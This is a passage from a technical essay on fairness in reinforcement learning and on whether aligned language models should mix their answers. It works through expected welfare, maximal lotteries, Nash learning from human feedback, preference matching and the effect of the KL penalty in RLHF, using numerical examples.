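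Fan and colleagues' learning algorithm keeps a running total of each person's rewards. At each step it adds the returns it predicts for each action to these totals, then takes the action that gives the highest W. They prove that its estimates converge, but not that the resulting policy is optimal. In a simulated taxi service with several routes, it achieved higher average Nash welfare than the alternatives they tried. Maximising a weighted sum of the routes' rewards gave the lowest Nash welfare, because the taxi favoured the shortest routes. A policy that served one route for 227 steps and then moved to the next did nearly as well as their algorithm.

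The theorems and experiments show what a system gives up to be fair in every episode and how it can pursue that fairness, but they don't show that the coin toss is unfair. Someone who thinks equal chances are enough will conclude from the example with 0.45 that expected welfare ranks the policies wrongly.

### The case for fairness on average

Two papers from 2026 take the opposite side. Both use the generalized Gini welfare function, which sorts people's returns from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, returns of (1, 0) score 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and returns of (½, ½) score 0.5.

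*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, June 2026) adopts welfare of expected returns as its objective and proves that some stochastic policy does at least as well as every deterministic one. This is a weak claim, because a deterministic policy is a stochastic policy whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. Their proof of a strict improvement relies on Jensen's inequality. Tossing a coin to choose between (1, 0) and (0, 1) raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5 if the welfare function W applies to the averages, but leaves it at 0.2 if W applies to each result. The advantage of randomising therefore comes from the choice of objective, so it can't justify that choice.

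Siddique and colleagues also prove that some policy with memory does at least as well as every policy without it. In their example, one person already has 10 and another has nothing, and the system can give 10 to the second person or 5 to each. With the same weights, giving 10 to the second person produces totals of (10, 10), which score 10, and giving 5 to each produces (15, 5), which scores 7. A system that ignores the past would compare only the new amounts, (0, 10) and (5, 5), and give 5 to each.

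The following example is a better argument for expected welfare. Suppose a fair coin decided which of two people got the first 10, and the system can now either give 5 to each or give 10 to the loser. Before the toss, each person expected 10 in total under either plan. Welfare of expected returns is therefore 10 under both, so it gives no reason to compensate the loser. Expected welfare is 10 if the system compensates the loser and 7 if it gives 5 to each. More generally, in a finite environment with discounted rewards, a policy without memory can match the expected returns of any policy with memory if it can randomise.

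In simulations of wildlife management and resource gathering, the June paper's algorithm with random actions had the highest welfare scores. In resource gathering, it also collected more in total but less evenly. Each simulation involves many steps, so random actions can even out results within an episode as well as chances across episodes. We can't tell from the scores which kind of equality produced the gain.

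In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), Siddique, Li and colleagues rejected expected welfare more directly, writing that it "cannot theoretically ensure fairness" because W is nonlinear. But nonlinearity only explains why the objectives differ, not which one is fair.

Siddique and colleagues' own method optimises expected welfare. Each step's reward is the amount by which that step raises W, given everyone's totals so far. Over an episode these rewards add up to W(G) minus the starting value, so their average over episodes is E[W(G)] minus that same value. Siddique and colleagues treat maximising E[W(G)] as equivalent to maximising W(E[G]), although the coin toss scores 0.2 on the first and 0.5 on the second. Their main welfare scores also average the returns before applying W, so they measure W(E[G]) rather than the E[W(G)] used in training.

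The method adjusts a trained system's action probabilities while it runs, leaving the system itself unchanged. One test was a harvesting task in which fairness meant balancing the harvest across four crops. The table compares versions of PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the four crops' rewards divided by their mean.

| Version of PPO | Total reward | Coefficient of variation | Reward from the least-harvested crop |
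|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for total reward | 700 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| The same, adjusted while running | 804 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Trained for welfare | 483 | 0.28 | 52 |

The adjustment raised the total and reduced inequality slightly, but one crop still yielded almost nothing. The adjustment did much better in the wildlife task, where the adjusted systems kept the rarer species at higher numbers than systems trained for welfare did. These findings are useful because they show an easy way to reduce inequality, but they are not evidence for averaging before applying W.

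### How long is an episode?

The disagreement shrinks when a system makes many small decisions about the same people. Suppose a clinic has one appointment a week and tosses a coin each time to decide which of the same two patients gets it. Nash welfare then depends on how many weeks count as one episode.

| Weeks in an episode | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare | Expected welfare as a share of the other |
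|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.62 | 81% |
| 100 | 50 | 49.7 | 99.5% |

Over 100 weeks the tosses nearly even out, so a policy with equal chances also produces nearly equal results. Taking turns achieves the maximum score on both objectives whenever the number of weeks is even. Fan and colleagues' simulated episodes last 10,000 steps, long enough for a system to make up for neglecting someone. The choice of objective matters most for large, rare goods such as a transplant or a school place.

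The length of the episode is a moral choice. If an episode lasts a day, expected welfare penalises a system for giving one patient all of Monday's care, even if the other gets all of Tuesday's. If it lasts a decade, a patient could go without care for years before the score fell.

### Gambles that are sure to end unequally

The economist Marc Fleurbaey gives a reason to care about results that doesn't rest on definition alone. In *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009), he imagines a change in the climate that will either help people near the poles and hurt people near the equator, or do the reverse. The distribution of well-being will be much worse either way. If everyone's expected well-being stays the same, someone who looks only at prospects must call the change harmless, even though they know it will end in catastrophe.

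Fleurbaey wants a ranking of risky prospects that meets three conditions. The ranking must respect statewise dominance. If everyone will share the same fate, whatever it turns out to be, the ranking must follow their expected utilities. If there is no risk, making everyone better off must count as an improvement.

He proves that any such ranking follows the expected value of the equally distributed equivalent, which is the amount of utility that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual distribution. For example, suppose W is the average of the square roots of people's utilities. If Ann has 4 and Bob has 0, W is (2 + 0)/2 = 1. W would also be 1 if they each had 1, so the equivalent is 1.

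| Prospect | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Expected average square root | Expected equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 1.41 | 2 |
| A toss decides who wins | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| Both win or both lose | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Only Ann gambles | (4, 2) | (0, 2) | 1.21 | 1.71 |

Ann and Bob each expect 2 from all four prospects. In the gamble where they either both win or both lose, they always end up equal, so a dislike of inequality gives no reason to object to it. The average square root still scores this gamble below equal shares, a mistake that the equivalent corrects.

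A designer using expected welfare could make the same mistake without noticing. The geometric mean and the sum of logarithms rank any two lists of results in the same order, but they can rank gambles differently. For example, two people might either get 2 each for certain or take a gamble in which they are equally likely to get 4 each or 1 each. The expected sum of logarithms is the same for both options, but the expected geometric mean is 2 for the certain option and 2.5 for the gamble.

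Ranking equal shares above the coin toss conflicts with the Pareto condition, because Ann and Bob are both indifferent between the two. Fleurbaey replies that they are indifferent only because neither knows who will lose. An impartial observer already knows that the toss will leave one person with 4 and the other with 0, and learning who gets which would not change the observer's judgement. If Ann and Bob knew how the coin would land, the loser would want equal shares, and Fleurbaey gives priority to that informed preference.

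This is a real argument, but following it can mean overriding people's strong preferences as well as their indifference. Suppose sharing is wasteful and leaves each person with only 1.2. Ann and Bob both strongly prefer the toss, from which each expects 2, but sharing still has the higher equivalent, 1.2 against 1, so a designer who follows it must refuse a gamble that both of them want to take.

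Another difficulty is that the score for a gamble can depend on people who face no risk. In the last row of the table, Ann is indifferent to her gamble and Bob has 2 whatever happens, yet the gamble lowers the score from 2 to 1.71 because of how she compares with him. Fleurbaey notes that people who face no risk include the dead, so decisions about the future could depend on how well past generations lived.

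Fleurbaey considers a rule that when some people face the same risk as each other and everyone else is unaffected, the ranking should follow the expected utilities of those at risk. He proves that this rule and statewise dominance together allow only a weighted sum of expected utilities, with no extra concern for equality. His argument compares three prospects that depend on a coin toss. In the first, Ann gets slightly more than 4 on heads and slightly more than 0 on tails, while Bob always gets 2. In the second, both always get 2. In the third, both get slightly less than 3 on heads and slightly less than 1 on tails. By the rule, the first is better than the second, and the second is better than the third. But if the differences are small enough, anyone who dislikes inequality prefers the third to the first whichever way the coin lands, so statewise dominance ranks the third above the first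 and contradicts the rule.

### Scoring both what people got and what they could have got

Fleurbaey's equivalent cannot rank a fair toss above simply giving Ann the prize unless the utilities already include the value of a fair chance. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, make that value explicit by evaluating a result partly by what might have happened instead. One of their formulas counts each person's result as a blend of what they got and what they expected.

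Suppose the blend gives equal weight to what each person gets and what they could expect to get, the prize is worth 4, and the score is the sum of the square roots of the blended amounts. If Ann gets the prize outright, the blended amounts are 4 and 0, so the score is 2. After a fair toss, the winner's blended amount is ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3 and the loser's is ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1, so the score is √3 + √1 ≈ 2.73. Equal shares give 2√2 ≈ 2.83. Many people rank the three the same way, with a fair toss better than favouritism and sharing better still.

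The difficulty returns when both people win or both lose. Each then counts as having 3 or 1, with an average score of 2.73, although they are indifferent between this gamble and a sure 2. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that the problem is general. If an evaluation ignores unaffected people and respects people's prospects whenever everyone shares the same fate, then under their other conditions it can take account of inequality in prospects but not in results. Designers who want to account for both kinds of inequality must give up one of these requirements.

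### Fair lotteries over nearly fair results

Another approach restricts the results first, then chooses a fair lottery among those that remain. Aziz, Freeman and colleagues study this approach for dividing indivisible goods in *Best of Both Worlds*. An allocation is envy-free if nobody values another person's goods more than their own. It is envy-free up to one good if removing a single item from the envied person's share would end any envy.

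Tossing a coin and giving everything to the winner is envy-free ex ante, but the loser gets nothing. Aziz and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that always finds a lottery that is envy-free ex ante and envy-free up to one good in every outcome. In their example, two people value four goods as follows:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
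| Person 2 | 90 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The algorithm has both people "eat" their favourite remaining good at the same speed. They start with good 1 and finish half of it each. Person 1 then eats good 2 while person 2 eats good 3, and they split good 4. Each portion becomes a probability, so each person has a ½ chance of good 1. The algorithm then divides each person's eating into successive portions of one whole good, which ensures that every result gives each person one good from each portion. This produces two allocations with equal chances:

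- Person 1 gets goods 1 and 2, and person 2 gets goods 3 and 4.
- Person 1 gets goods 2 and 4, and person 2 gets goods 1 and 3.

In the first allocation, person 2 values their own goods at 7 and envies person 1's share, which they value at 93. Without good 1, they would value that share at 3. In the second, person 1 values their own goods at 30 and person 2's share at 70, which falls to 10 without good 1. Before the draw, person 1's expected value is 57.5 and person 2's is 51, so both do better than the 50 they would expect from a coin toss that gives the winner everything.

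The guarantee about results doesn't help in the clinic, because removing the only appointment always ends the envy. It can also conflict with efficiency if chances must be fair too. Suppose person 1 values two goods at 1 and 2, and person 2 values them at 1 and 3. If results must be envy-free up to one good, each person gets one good. Giving good 2 to person 1 is inefficient in a strict sense, because person 1 would be just as happy with good 1 and half of good 2, and person 2 would prefer the other half of good 2 to good 1. Avoiding this inefficiency means always giving good 2 to person 2, so person 1 has no chance of getting it and envies person 2 even ex ante.

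Aziz and colleagues also consider a weaker standard of efficiency, which rules out a result only if another whole-item allocation is better for someone and worse for nobody. They prove that no lottery can always meet this standard, be envy-free up to one good in every result and be envy-free ex ante for all valuations that fit people's rankings of the goods. They left open whether this is possible when the lottery only has to be envy-free ex ante for people's actual valuations.

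Under this approach, a learning system uses two kinds of score. An output-level reward can measure whether each allocation is nearly fair, but assessing people's chances requires a distribution-level objective.

### Should close scores lead to a draw?

So far, people's claims or valuations have been known, but in practice an organisation often has only a model's estimate of who would benefit most. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that the organisation should not simply give a scarce resource to whoever scores highest, because people with lower scores can have claims to it too.

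Suppose two patients score 71 and 70 for expected benefit, and each score has a standard error of 5. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that the first patient would really benefit more is only about 56%. A rule that always chooses the higher score would still treat the first patient every time.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a draw, however. If the scores are right on average, the first patient's expected benefit is still one point higher, and an even draw gives up half a point. Someone who cares only about total benefit should therefore choose the first patient. But because the scores are so close, giving both patients a fair chance would lose little expected benefit. With scores of 90 and 50, an even draw would lose 20 points, and it would be much harder to argue that the two patients have equal claims.

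Randomising can also make results more equal when many organisations use the same model. Suppose ten employers each have one interview to offer, and the model ranks the same one of two applicants first every time. That applicant gets ten interviews and the other gets none. If each employer instead tosses its own coin to choose, both applicants expect five interviews, and the chance that either gets none is about 1 in 500. But if all ten employers share one toss, one applicant again gets every interview. The Nash welfare of expected returns is 5 whether the employers toss separately or together, but expected Nash welfare is about 4.7 with separate tosses and 0 with a shared one.

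## When people disagree, should a model mix its answers?

In most of the examples so far, the options deserved equal or nearly equal weight. But when people disagree about which answer is better, the two sides are rarely the same size. Suppose people ask a model to suggest a hot drink. "Coffee" and "tea" are both acceptable answers, but 60% of people prefer "coffee" and 40% prefer "tea".

A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to these preferences scores coffee higher than tea by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so a policy that maximises the reward always suggests coffee. It would do the same if the split were 51 to 49, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. A policy that matched the split would suggest coffee 60% of the time and tea 40%.

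### Pleasing the most people or representing them all

If each person asks once and the model knows nothing about them, always suggesting coffee gives 60% of people the answer they prefer. Matching the split gives only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of people the answer they prefer. If the majority's share is p, matching lowers the percentage by (1 − p)(2p − 1). The loss is tiny when opinion is almost evenly divided and largest when it splits 75 to 25, where the loss is 12.5 percentage points.

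That is a good argument for the majority's answer when the aim is to please whoever is asking, but not when the aim is to represent a population. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "distributional pluralism" for a model that is as likely to give each answer as the members of a chosen population are. The intended uses include simulating a population and testing a survey before sending it to real people. If a model says "coffee" in all 1,000 simulated interviews, every interview is believable but the survey's result is wrong.

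How often a model picks each option can also matter when it decides repeatedly for the same group. Suppose an office has one urn, and an assistant chooses each morning what goes into it. If it always chooses coffee, 40% of the staff never get the drink they want. If it chooses each drink in proportion to how many people want it, they get theirs about two days in five, although fewer people get the drink they want on an average day. The reasoning resembles the argument for equal chances at the clinic, except that the larger group gets the larger share.

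Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A model that matches a population will repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless someone first rules those answers out. It is unclear whose opinions a general chatbot should match, and for many open-ended questions nobody has data on how often people would give each answer. Randomness is also unwelcome where a model's behaviour has to be predictable. Xiao and colleagues would match opinions only on prompts that have no single correct answer.

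Researchers have measured mismatches between models and public opinion far more often than they have tried to correct them through training, according to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026). They also use the term "distributional" loosely. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reclassifies one project that its creators had called distributional, because they tested whether a model covered the range of human answers, not whether it gave each answer at the right frequency. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) proposes a method that works without survey data on the question. It asks a model to answer from many demographic perspectives and weights the answers by the make-up of the population.

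### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues define a preference-matching policy as one whose probabilities follow the fitted rewards:

π(y) = e^r(y) / Σ e^r(y′),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. With only two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, so coffee gets 60%. To train such a policy, they add the policy's entropy to the expected reward:

F(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − Σ π(y) ln π(y).

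Entropy, the second part of this score, is zero for a policy that always gives the same output and largest for one that spreads its probability evenly. Only the difference between rewards matters, so we can set r(coffee) = ln 0.6 and r(tea) = ln 0.4.

| Policy | Expected reward | Entropy | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always coffee | −0.51 | 0 | −0.51 |
| Coffee 60%, tea 40% | −0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Even split | −0.71 | 0.69 | −0.02 |
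| Always tea | −0.92 | 0 | −0.92 |

F is a distribution-level objective because the entropy depends on the policy's own probabilities. The entropy's weight has to be exactly 1; halving it would raise coffee's share to 69%. Xiao and colleagues prove that, among bonuses that depend only on an output's probability, the entropy bonus with weight 1 is the only one that works, apart from added terms that do not change the best policy.

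In their first attempt to use the matching bonus, the small model OPT-1.3B stopped writing readable text. A language model can produce an enormous number of meaningless strings, and a bonus for spreading probability rewards it for producing them. They then applied the bonus only to responses that resembled natural language. Compared with standard RLHF, this reduced a measure of the distance between the policy and the proportions implied by the reward model by 41% for OPT-1.3B and by 29% for the larger Llama-2-7B. Because this measure compares the policy with the reward model, these figures do not show how closely either model matched actual people.

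Even a perfect match to the rewards can misrepresent people if an answer comes in several wordings. Suppose people are indifferent between the answers "coffee" and "a cup of coffee", and 60% prefer either one to "tea". The two coffee answers have equal rewards, so the formula gives each of them 37.5% and tea 25%. Coffee's total is now 75%, up from 60% with only one wording, although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that near-duplicates cause this kind of distortion whenever a method fits Bradley–Terry rewards, and that language models produce near-duplicates all the time.

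### Three answers and no winner

With three or more answers, it may not be clear what the majority wants. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, describe three people who rank three colours:

| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Red | Green | Blue |
| Second choice | Blue | Red | Green |
| Third choice | Green | Blue | Red |

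Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a loop, known as a Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that some reward can reproduce all the majority's preferences if and only if there is no such cycle.

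Suppose raters compare each pair of colours equally often. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards make each colour's predicted average win rate equal its actual one. Each colour wins two-thirds of its comparisons against one colour and one-third against the other, so it wins half overall, and all three colours get the same reward. Every mixture of the three therefore has the same expected reward.

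Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) show in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* that the tie depends on raters comparing each pair equally often. If they compare only red with blue and blue with green, red gets the highest reward and the policy always outputs "red". The fitted rewards also imply that 80% of people prefer red to green, although only a third do. If raters left out a different pair, a different answer would win.

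### A contest between policies

Imagine instead that two policies compete. Each draws one colour, and a person chosen at random picks the colour they prefer. If both draw the same colour, each has a ½ chance of winning. The table gives the first policy's win rate against a rival that always names one colour.

| First policy | Against red | Against blue | Against green | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
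| Always red | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always blue | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Half red, half blue | 5/12 | 7/12 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| Equal mixture of all three | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

As in rock-paper-scissors, each colour on its own loses to some other colour by two to one, but no rival beats the equal mixture on average. That includes rivals that mix colours, because a mixture's win rate is an average of its colours' win rates.

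Write P(y ≻ y′) for the share of people who prefer y to y′. A policy's worst-case win rate is

w(π) = min over y′ of Σ π(y) P(y ≻ y′).

Against any one rival colour, the sum is linear in π, so a mixture of two policies gets the weighted average of their win rates. Each policy's win rate against that rival is at least its own worst case, so the mixture's worst case is at least the same weighted average of the two worst cases. This makes w concave. The mixture's worst case can be strictly higher than that average when the two policies have different worst rivals. For example, red does worst against green and blue does worst against red, and tossing a coin between red and blue raises w from 1/3 to 5/12. The coin-toss test therefore shows that no output-level reward can express this objective.

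A maximal lottery is a distribution with a win rate of at least ½ against every other distribution. Peter Fishburn developed the idea in 1984, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) credits Germain Kreweras with an earlier version in 1965. A maximal lottery always exists, by von Neumann's theorem about two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turned the same idea into a training method. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first. They then look for

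π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a person prefers a response from π to one from π′. When both players use π*, neither can gain by changing policy alone, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this objective produces a maximal lottery, provided that people who are indifferent choose at random. In practice, Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty, which moves the result towards the reference model.

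During training, the current policy writes one response and an opponent writes another. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting model. A preference model estimates the probability that the first response is preferred, and that estimate becomes its reward, so the same response earns different rewards as the opponent changes. If the opponent mostly says "red", "green" earns a high reward. Once the policy and the opponent have both shifted towards "green", "blue" earns more. The policy's average win rate against a copy of itself is always ½, so a designer cannot use it to measure progress.

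### What the experiments found

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the cycle on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, using 2,048 simulated comparisons of the three colours. The model always output "green" after standard RLHF, but output each colour about 33% of the time after self-play training.

In a second test, two-fifths of the simulated people ranked red first, green second and blue third, and the other three-fifths ranked blue first, red second and green third. Self-play made the model say "blue", the majority's first choice, almost every time. RLHF made it say "red", but when the researchers removed green from the options, the model trained with RLHF said "blue" instead.

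RLHF chose red because a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to balanced comparisons ranks answers by their average win rate against the alternatives. This matches the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points for each place in a person's ranking. Red scores 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Maximising a fitted reward therefore gives the majority's answer when there are two options, but not always when there are three. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as a failure, but that is less clear if the aim is a compromise, because everybody ranks red first or second and two-fifths of people rank blue last.

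Larger experiments have mostly measured how often people or other models pick one model's answers over another's. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that one of Munos and colleagues' models beat its RLHF counterpart 59.8% of the time at summarising text. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented a related method and raised the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. GPT-4o was also the teacher and the judge, which may have inflated the gain. The method's theoretical guarantee applies to a mixture of all the policies produced during training, but Tsai and colleagues kept only one. These win rates don't show whether a model varies its answers when people disagree.

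How often mixing would be needed is also uncertain. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without ties, the unpenalised method mixes answers exactly when no answer beats all the others. In their statistical model of how people rank answers, the chance of such a winner shrinks towards zero as the number of answers grows. But that model gives every possible ranking some chance, so it is a poor guide to prompts on which people agree about most answers.

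Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, used votes from the public leaderboard LMArena to calculate a maximal lottery over whole AI models. It put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the lottery with the best guarantee for every language group included four models. One model can therefore win the pooled votes even when some groups would choose differently.

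### Why compete with an imaginary rival?

The model has no rival when a user asks it for a colour, so the game needs another justification. One is that the game avoids breaking a tie by accident, as RLHF did when it settled on green.

Another argument concerns total benefit. Halpern and colleagues consider how much average utility a policy might lose because comparisons contain so little information about how strongly people feel. In their setting, people's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, and η measures how reliably people choose the option that gives them more utility. When η is large, the best possible average utility can be up to about η/2 times what a maximal lottery achieves, and no rule that uses one comparison per person has a better guarantee. For a policy that maximises the fitted reward, the worst-case ratio is at least about η. Someone who cares only about total utility therefore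 has a reason to use maximal lotteries, although typical losses may be much smaller than the worst ones.

The guarantee of an even contest holds only before the draw. Pásztor and colleagues study a game in which the rival sees the first player's answer before replying. The worst-case score is then

Σ π(y) × [min over y′ of P(y ≻ y′)].

The part in brackets is a fixed number for each answer, so this is an ordinary expected reward, and a mixture can't score higher than the best single answer. In the cycle, every colour and every mixture scores 1/3, because a critic who has already seen the answer can always name a colour that two-thirds of people prefer, such as green when the answer is "red".

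### A maximal lottery ignores the 40%

In the coffee and tea example, a policy suggests coffee with probability p. Against a rival that always says "coffee", its win rate is 0.5p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.1p. Against one that always says "tea", it is 0.5 + 0.1p. The worst case is therefore 0.4 + 0.1p, which is highest when p = 1. A policy that matches the 60/40 split in preferences loses to "always coffee" by 46% to 54%.

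The maximal lottery thus suggests coffee every time, just as reward maximisation does. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, and add that a tiny shift in opinion around 50% would switch both methods from one answer to the other. Munos and colleagues had argued that their method reflects the diversity of human preferences better than RLHF and responds more smoothly to changes in the population. That is true in their example, which was a cycle, but not when there are two answers with unequal support.

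Even in a cycle, the probabilities don't have to match the share of people who hold each view. Suppose 45% of people rank the colours as Ana does, 35% as Carla does and 20% as Bob does. Majority preferences still form a cycle, but the three approaches give quite different results.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first choices | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Maximising the fitted reward | 0% | 100% | 0% |
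| Maximal lottery | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Blue has the highest average win rate, because 80% of people prefer it to green. But 65% prefer red to blue, so a policy that often answered "blue" would be easy to beat. The maximal lottery gives green three times as much probability as blue, although fewer people rank green first.

Changing the payoffs of the game does not solve the problem. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that no payoff defined as a smooth function of the pairwise preferences can guarantee a single equilibrium that matches a target split, even when a Bradley–Terry model describes the preferences perfectly.

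Pairwise comparisons may not determine what share of people rank each answer first. If half of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every comparison is a tie and nobody's first choice is B. If the two rankings are B, A, C and C, A, B, every comparison is still a tie, but B is the first choice of half. Kim and colleagues therefore use upper limits. If only 35% of people prefer blue to red, for example, at most 35% can have blue as their first choice. Their method sets each answer's probability in proportion to its lowest such limit. This recovers the shares exactly in the 45/35/20 example, but gives each answer a third in both of the tied cases.

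Kim and colleagues also prove that no rule can always choose an answer that beats all the others and still guarantee every group some fraction of its share. They tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF and Nash learning beat a random choice of film about 78% and 77% of the time, but gave at least one group's favourite no chance of being chosen. The proportional method beat a random choice only 60% of the time, but every group's favourite got at least 49% of its proportional share on average. When they used the proportional method to train a language model to name favourite colours, the worst-served group got only 9% of its share.

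### Two different reasons to mix

Adding a fourth colour shows how the two reasons for mixing differ. Suppose Ana, Bob and Carla can also choose yellow, and each ranks it just below their favourite. Two of the three then prefer yellow to red, two prefer it to blue and two prefer it to green.

Someone who mixed red, blue and green because every colour lost to another should now say "yellow" every time, as the maximal lottery does. Someone who mixed them because each person deserves a share should keep naming each of those colours a third of the time and never say "yellow", which is nobody's first choice. Yellow seems the better answer if the three people are painting a shared room, but it would be a mistake in a simulated survey of favourite colours.

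## What does ordinary RLHF do to the spread of outputs?

The usual RLHF objective combines expected reward with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model from which training starts. With this penalty, a mixture of answers can score higher than any single answer, but the highest-scoring mixture depends on the reference model's output probabilities, regardless of the proportions people want.

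### The KL penalty and its optimum

With the penalty, the objective is

J_β(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Here π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of output y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policy matches the reference model and positive otherwise.

To find the best policy, define a distribution

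π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective leaves

J_β(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π*(y)).

The first term is the same for every policy. The sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is zero only when the two are equal, so π* is the single best policy. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) therefore recommends thinking of this kind of training as matching a target distribution.

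Dividing one probability by another removes Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × e^((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the KL penalty has two parts. The first is a distribution-level bonus of β times the policy's entropy. The second adds β ln π_ref(y) to the reward for each output y, which is an ordinary output-level reward that favors outputs the reference model was likely to produce. The preference matching of Xiao and colleagues uses an entropy bonus without the second part.

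### A reference model that names A 90% of the time

Suppose the clinic's reference model names A in 90% of replies, perhaps because A comes first on the list. The table shows how often the best policy names A.

| Reward for A minus reward for B | β = 0.5 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.7% | 98.5% | Over 99.99% |
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| −0.1 | 88% | 54.9% | 0.04% |
| −0.11 | 87.8% | 50% | 0.02% |

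If A and B have equal rewards, the split stays at 90/10 for every value of β. With β = 0.05, a reward 0.1 higher for A multiplies its 9-to-1 odds by e², which raises its share to 98.5%. At the same β, the split becomes even if B's reward is higher than A's by 0.05 × ln 9, or about 0.11.

These differences in reward are small. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means 52.5% of raters prefer A. So a slight preference among raters, or a little noise in their choices, is enough to make B almost disappear from the policy's outputs.

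When rewards are equal, the penalty also makes standard RLHF score the always-A policy above an even split, which is the opposite of what the clinic would want. The even split has a KL divergence of 0.51 from the 90/10 reference model, while always naming A has a divergence of only 0.11.

Controlling the total divergence doesn't solve this. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first project to apply RLHF to language models chose a target divergence and adjusted β by at most 2% per update to stay near it. But a policy that names A 74% of the time is about as far from the reference model as one that names A every time, so the same target allows a move in either direction.

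### Writing the desired proportions into the reward

The formula for the optimum also works backwards. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, set out the inversion, which is the basis of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that fits a policy to people's comparisons without a separate reward model. If a designer wants the proportions p*(y), the reward

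r(y) = β ln(p*(y)/π_ref(y))

makes them optimal, because multiplying π_ref(y) by e^(r(y)/β) then gives p*(y). This works for any target that gives some probability to every output the reference model can produce. An output with a target probability of zero would need a reward of minus infinity.

For an even split at the clinic, with β = 0.05, the rewards are

r(A) = 0.05 × ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ −0.03 and r(B) = 0.05 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.08.

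The objective now ranks every policy by its divergence from the even split, so the even split scores highest, and a policy that always outputs A scores the same as one that always outputs B. This is consistent with the earlier result that no output-level reward can express equal chances, because the KL penalty depends on the policy's whole distribution.

However, these rewards no longer measure the quality of the replies. If the clinic listed B first and the reference model named B 90% of the time, the two rewards would be swapped, even though neither patient's claim had changed. Halving β without recalculating the rewards would turn the even split into 10% A and 90% B. A system that used the same rewards to choose the best of several drafts would pick B whenever any of them named B.

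A designer who uses this method must also know the reference model's probabilities and the right proportions for each prompt, and raters' comparisons of single replies don't provide either.

### Collapse that the objective asks for

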